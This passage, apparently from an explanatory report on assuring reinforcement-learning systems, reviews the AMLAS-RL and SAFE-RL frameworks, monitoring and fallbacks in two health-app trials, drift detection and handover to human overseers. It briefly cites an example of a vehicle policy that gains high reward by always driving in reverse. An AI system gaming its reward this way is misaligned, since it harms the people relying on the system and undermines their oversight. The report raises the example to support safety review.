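An error in the printed procedure may have contributed. The program estimates trust as acceptances divided by acceptances plus refusals. After each round, the printed procedure adds half of the predicted trust to both counts, but it should add half of the predicted distrust to the refusal count. With counts of 9 and 1 and a predicted trust of 0.9, the estimate falls from 0.90 to 0.87 when it should stay the same. If the program followed the printed version, every estimate drifted towards 0.5, whatever the households did.

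The researchers also tried a quota, which penalised the organisation for serving fewer than half of the households. When serving and saving counted equally, the quota increased fairness and trust but left the organisation worse off. When saving counted for much more, the quota reduced fairness and trust and also left the organisation worse off.

The study is a simulation, with no data from real communities and only five runs for each setting. The researchers chose the weights in the trust formula themselves. Under the printed settings, the total quality of service is at most 1, so the average benefit across 15 households cannot exceed 0.07. Even a perfectly fair policy would then leave average trust at about 0.25. The model is a good reason to include refusals in a test, but it can't be used to predict how much trust a real policy would gain or lose. A pipeline owner could start with a simpler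 simulation of what happens if crews skip a tenth of the recommended treatments.

### Building a safety case with AMLAS-RL

A safety case is a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to evidence. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing method for building one, AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. Their version, AMLAS-RL, has six stages, which they demonstrate on a simulated delivery vehicle:

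1. **Scope.** The team describes the system and its surroundings and sets safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements for the policy.** The team translates these into requirements for the learned part. Here they stay the same, because the policy controls the whole vehicle.
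3. **Data.** A learning agent generates its own data, so the team writes plans for training and testing instead of collecting a fixed data set. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers don't see.
4. **Learning.** The developers design the reward, train the policy, record their choices and run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate team tests the policy, including in situations where it is likely to struggle.
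6. **Deployment.** The team tests the policy inside the complete system and logs the sequences of events that lead to errors.

The table shows the vehicle's results. The verification team calculated the figures in the last column from a simplified mathematical model, which they built from 5,000 runs.

| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 runs | Verifiers, 500 random runs | Verifiers, 250 runs starting near the obstacle | Model |
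|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle but met them all otherwise. Imrie and colleagues therefore recommended returning to stage 3 and did not deploy the vehicle, which would have passed on the developers' tests alone.

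The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. With 1,000 runs, a result of 60.2% has a 95% lower bound of about 57.7%, so the tests did not establish the required 60%. Likewise, the 57.6% near the obstacle could be bad luck. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the test results include only an average. If the vehicle spent 5 steps there in 80% of missions and 60 steps in the rest, the average would be 16, even though a fifth of missions broke the limit. The developers' figures imply that about 32% of missions ended with an empty battery, which the requirement allows, but someone would have to fetch those vehicles.

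The paper also contains two mistakes that a careful reviewer should catch. Its printed formulas for the model check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so they require collisions in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. The results suggest that the programs were correct, but a safety case needs someone to check that the formula, the program and the written requirement agree.

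### Questions that need evidence

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents SAFE-RL, which groups 17 questions under three goals: readiness for real conditions, risk management and human control. The developer must support each answer with evidence. The researchers chose questions because a traditional safety case starts from a claim that the system is safe, which can encourage its writers to look only for evidence that supports it.

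Three experts applied SAFE-RL to their own projects. The first project was about keeping drones apart, the second about drone batteries and routes, and the third about small ground vehicles, although the abstract describes all three as drone applications. One question was whether the system can detect unfamiliar states or hostile interference. The first expert described a statistical test that compares new observations with the training data. The second wrote "I don't have a complete answer" and assumed that some detector would already be on board, yet the published table has a tick beside this answer. The third expert, when asked what information the human overseer sees, replied that nobody oversees the vehicles once they are in use.

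These answers show what work remains. A lower bound on return would not show that a drone has no detector for unfamiliar states, or that nobody can take over a vehicle. The two frameworks also cover who set the requirements, whether independent testers looked for weak points, and whether investigators could reconstruct a failure. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that earns a high reward by always driving in reverse, which could damage its load.

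But neither framework supplies the missing evidence. A team can complete every stage with a poor simulator or answer every question with a plan it never carries out. Dearstyne and colleagues did not test whether projects that used SAFE-RL became safer, and all three experts had helped develop it. An approver should therefore read the evidence behind each claim. For example, the claim that "the hazard zone prevents neglect of deep corrosion" needs a test on deeply corroded pipes. Such a test would have shown that the hazard zone in Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's experiment took effect far too late.

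### What went wrong in two health apps

A safety case describes a system at the time of approval. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened afterwards in trials of two phone apps. Oralytics encouraged 79 dental patients to brush their teeth well, for 70 days each. MiWaves aimed to help 122 young adults use less cannabis, for 30 days each. In both trials, a reinforcement-learning program decided twice a day whether to send a message and kept updating its policy.

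The researchers sort problems into three levels.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Harms participants' experience or spoils the data | Far too many messages | Fix at once |
| Yellow | Stops the program from learning or choosing actions | Current data fail to arrive | Use a fallback, then repair |
| Green | Affects later analysis | Nobody recorded a repair | Complete the record |

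A fallback is a substitute procedure that the team agrees on in advance. Each morning, Oralytics prepared a backup schedule of messages for the rest of each patient's trial. The learning program crashed twice, and each time the phones used the latest schedule until the program was running again the next day. MiWaves sent a message with probability 0.5 if it could not choose an action, and kept its previous policy if an update failed.

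Most of the reported failures started outside the learning program. Early in the Oralytics trial, staff noticed that very few patients had messages scheduled. The learning program was working correctly, but the software that passed on its decisions had not waited for all the schedules and had sent some patients blank ones. The team fixed this the next business day.

On the first day of MiWaves, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but the learning program did not receive the updated list of participants. As a result, one participant received the action chosen for another. The team corrected the fault within a day and added a check that the lists matched. Later, the server twice ran short of memory, which crashed the program and its database. The team added memory and an automatic warning, which worked when memory ran low again.

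Both trials also checked for an unreasonable number of messages and for action probabilities outside fixed limits, but neither check found a problem. An approver who monitored only the policy's choices would therefore have missed the blank schedules and the mixed-up participants, so someone also has to check what reaches the patient or the crew.

To evaluate the next policy, the analyst also needs to know exactly when each fallback was running. Suppose the log gives the probability of sending a message as 0.9, but a fallback was running and the true probability was 0.5. The importance weight for that decision would be too small by a factor of 1.8, and ten such decisions in one episode would make the episode's weight too small by a factor of about 357.

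A random choice is an acceptable fallback for reminders to brush teeth, but for a pipeline or an intensive care patient, the fallback has to be the existing policy or a person.

### Drift and unfamiliar states

Trella and colleagues' yellow level covers technical faults but not drift, meaning gradual changes in the conditions or in how the system responds to actions. All their software checks could pass while the policy became steadily less suitable.

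Waiting for failures is a slow way to detect a change. Suppose an owner has 100 pipes that normally suffer one failure a year in total, and the true rate doubles. To keep false alarms below 5% a year, the owner could raise the alarm only after four or more failures in a year, which would detect the doubling in only 14% of years. Monthly inspections provide 1,200 measurements a year, so comparing actual corrosion with the simulator's predictions should reveal a change much sooner. Frequent checks need stricter limits, though, because twelve independent monthly checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years.

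Unfamiliar states need a separate check, because a single unusual pipe may not change any average. The first drone expert in the SAFE-RL study used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a new state is from the average of the training data. If the measurements are uncorrelated, it is

√(((x₁ − m₁) / s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂) / s₂)² + …)

where x is a new measurement, m is the average in the training data and s is the standard deviation. The full version also allows for correlations. Suppose logged defects average 3 mm deep and 100 mm long, with standard deviations of 1 mm and 30 mm. A defect 6.5 mm deep and 100 mm long has a distance of 3.5, while one 3 mm deep and 130 mm long has a distance of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids the problem of units that affected the unknown zone's distance rule.

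The method can still miss gaps. If the logs contain only new pipes and badly corroded ones, a half-corroded pipe will be close to the average and look familiar. Also checking the distance to the nearest logged state would reveal the gap.

### Handing over and going back

The policy may hand a decision to a person when it meets an unfamiliar state, as it does when the barriers block every action. This handover needs testing because the person taking over must have enough time, the relevant information and a colleague to consult. In the intensive care experiment, junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, so handing a decision to a junior doctor working alone would remove an important safeguard.

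The approver should also decide in advance when the existing policy will return. For the pipeline, the plan might look like this:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Inspection data are missing or impossible | Repeat the inspection and let an engineer decide |
| A pipe is in an unfamiliar state | Let an engineer decide for that pipe |
| Corrosion is growing faster than predicted on many pipes | Suspend the new policy and find the cause |
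| A crew receives a forbidden instruction | Stop the new policy on every pipe and check the barriers |

The plan needs to name someone who can stop the policy without first proving that it is at fault. The company also has to keep the existing policy in working order and retain the staff who know how to use it.

Going back to the existing policy is not always safe. If more acidic gas has made the pipes corrode faster, the existing policy may be as unsuitable as the new one. The new policy may also have left pipes in states that the existing policy rarely encountered. For example, the new policy might let a pipe corrode further than usual before coating it. If the switch comes before the coating, an existing policy that rarely uses coatings could leave the pipe exposed. The tester can check for this in simulation by switching from the new policy to the existing one partway through an episode.

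Gazi and colleagues treat practical use as a cycle in which people analyse the data after each deployment and revise the system before the next. Before reinstating a suspended policy, the approver should ask for the cause of the suspension, evidence that the repair works, and a new lower bound from fresh data.
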